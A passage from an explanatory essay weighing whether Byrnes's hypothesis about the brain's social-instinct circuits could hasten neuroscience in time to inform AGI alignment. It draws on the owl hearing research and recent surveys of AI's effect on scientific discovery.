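A wiring map of the whole brain could make the hypothesis more useful. Byrnes thinks a full map of a mouse's connections is years rather than decades away. He thinks that with enough money, even a human map is possible before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. A map would show which cells receive signals from an innate face detector, but researchers would still need a reason to start there.

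Researchers already have the tools to follow up such leads in mice. The Asterisk essay describes work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard on hypothalamic neurons involved in loneliness, and from David Anderson's at Caltech on a circuit that controls mating. An explicit hypothesis might lead such groups to test how an animal responds to another's feelings, which they might otherwise not do for years.

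### Why it might save little

The first difficulty is measuring the human brain. According to an interview published by the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, the human hypothalamus is very small and hard to see with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the usual method for imaging brain activity in people. fMRI also tracks changes in blood flow, which take seconds, while Byrnes's circuit acts within a fraction of a second. Pupil size can follow arousal over about a second, and skin conductance is slower. A good hypothesis might therefore go untested for a long time for lack of a method, as the model of fly motion detection did.

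Animal experiments avoid this problem, but their results may not apply to people, just as findings in owls did not all hold in mammals. Mice are much closer to people than owls are to cats, but even gerbils and cats, which are both mammals, have quite different best delays. In the Asterisk account of Byrnes's theory, the learning subsystem is built in much the same way across mammals, while the steering signals suit each species' way of life. A mouse's predictors might therefore work like a person's, while its innate social circuits, which alignment researchers want to understand, could be quite different. The essay suggests comparing related species with different social instincts, which would make the differences useful as evidence but also multiply the number of experiments.

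Researchers could also settle on one model too early. There is little sign of this yet in neuroscience, where Byrnes complains that researchers neglect the hypothalamus and brainstem in favour of the cortex. The risk is greater among people who want an answer for AI safety, because they are short of time and have few detailed proposals to choose from. Byrnes has already changed his own model on one point. He used to think people crave admiration from those they admire, but now thinks they crave it from anyone whose reactions seem to matter a great deal. He deserves credit for the change, but he made it because the new version fitted everyday experience better. Everyday experience fits many models, just as early listening experiments fitted both Jeffress's model and von Békésy's.

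### Would the answer come in time, and would it help?

Saving a few years matters most if it lets researchers find the circuit before somebody builds brain-like AGI rather than after. Suppose finding the circuit would take 15 years without a hypothesis, and brain-like AGI is ten years away. Saving two years would be too little. Saving seven, the most the theory could have saved in the owl if it doubled the speed of the work, would give alignment researchers two years to use the result. Partial answers might help sooner, but the Asterisk essay predicts that even refining and testing Byrnes's hypotheses would need large brain-mapping projects and "more than a few years".

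The deadline depends on what kind of AI people build. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes argues that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm in and around the cortex that is more powerful than large language models, and that someone will eventually copy or reinvent it. If language models are enough for AGI, as many AI researchers think, studying the brain's steering circuits may do little to help make it safe. By 2026, language models were solving open problems in mathematics, which makes it harder to be sure that general intelligence needs a different design. Byrnes could still be right, since an algorithm that learns continuously, as people do, might overtake them.

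Even a correct account of the brain would leave much of the alignment work undone. The circuit produces spite and status-seeking as well as compassion, so designers would have to decide what to leave out and then check that the rest still worked. Byrnes turned to this problem in 2025 after sensing diminishing returns from neuroscience. He found it much harder than devising the hypothesis and compared it to wading through waist-deep mud.

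### Whether AI changes the pace

AI could shorten the search. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) quotes an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of biology and medicine into five to ten. With that roughly tenfold speed-up, a 15-year search would take about 18 months.

Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, gives a reason to doubt it. If a fraction *p* of a project becomes *s* times as fast, the whole project takes

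(1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*

of its original time. When reading and thinking of hypotheses make up 5 per cent of the work, doing them 100 times as fast saves just under 5 per cent, or about nine months in 15 years. The share may be larger here, because Byrnes spent several years of full-time effort reaching his hypothesis. But that work is already done, and most of what remains is testing.

The best recent evidence on where AI helps is *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists surveyed said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) adds that about 44 per cent thought their main bottleneck had moved to later stages,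 such as experiments and data collection. The 637 respondents came from online panels, which may have attracted people who use AI a lot.

These answers suggest that testing limits many projects, but a backlog can grow even while testing speeds up. Suppose a laboratory used to think of ten hypotheses a year and test all ten. If AI raises these numbers to 30 and 15, the backlog grows by 15 a year even though the laboratory tests 50% more hypotheses than before. The backlog could also consist largely of poor ideas. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu said that the study had not assessed the ideas' quality, though he suspected that many were worth considering.

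For a hypothesis about social instincts, the kind of test matters more than the average speed-up from AI. Codreanu expects faster progress in fields that can test ideas entirely on computers. James Zou, who builds automated virtual laboratories at Stanford, told Hall that experiments with animals are much harder to automate. Konishi's group spent years breeding owls and keeping electrodes working, and AI would not have saved much of that work. It could help more with wiring maps, because software can trace neurons through microscope images far faster than people can.

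In Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study, 98 per cent of the scientists surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports that this figure comes from 250 people's answers about an imaginary discovery ten years away, so it measures expectations rather than results. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats validating AI-generated ideas as the most urgent question for science funders.

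If AI makes hypotheses plentiful, having one will save less time than it might have in 1948. A laboratory that can run only a few experiments will gain more from a hypothesis that one of them could rule out. The goose sketch comes closer to being such a hypothesis than the compassion circuit does. AI could suggest rivals to Byrnes's circuit and work out where their predictions differ, which physiologists did not do for Jeffress's and van Bergeijk's models until 2001. But AI could also narrow the range of hypotheses that get tested. About half of the scientists in Codreanu's survey said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, and laboratories that ask similar AI models for the most plausible circuit may all test the same one.
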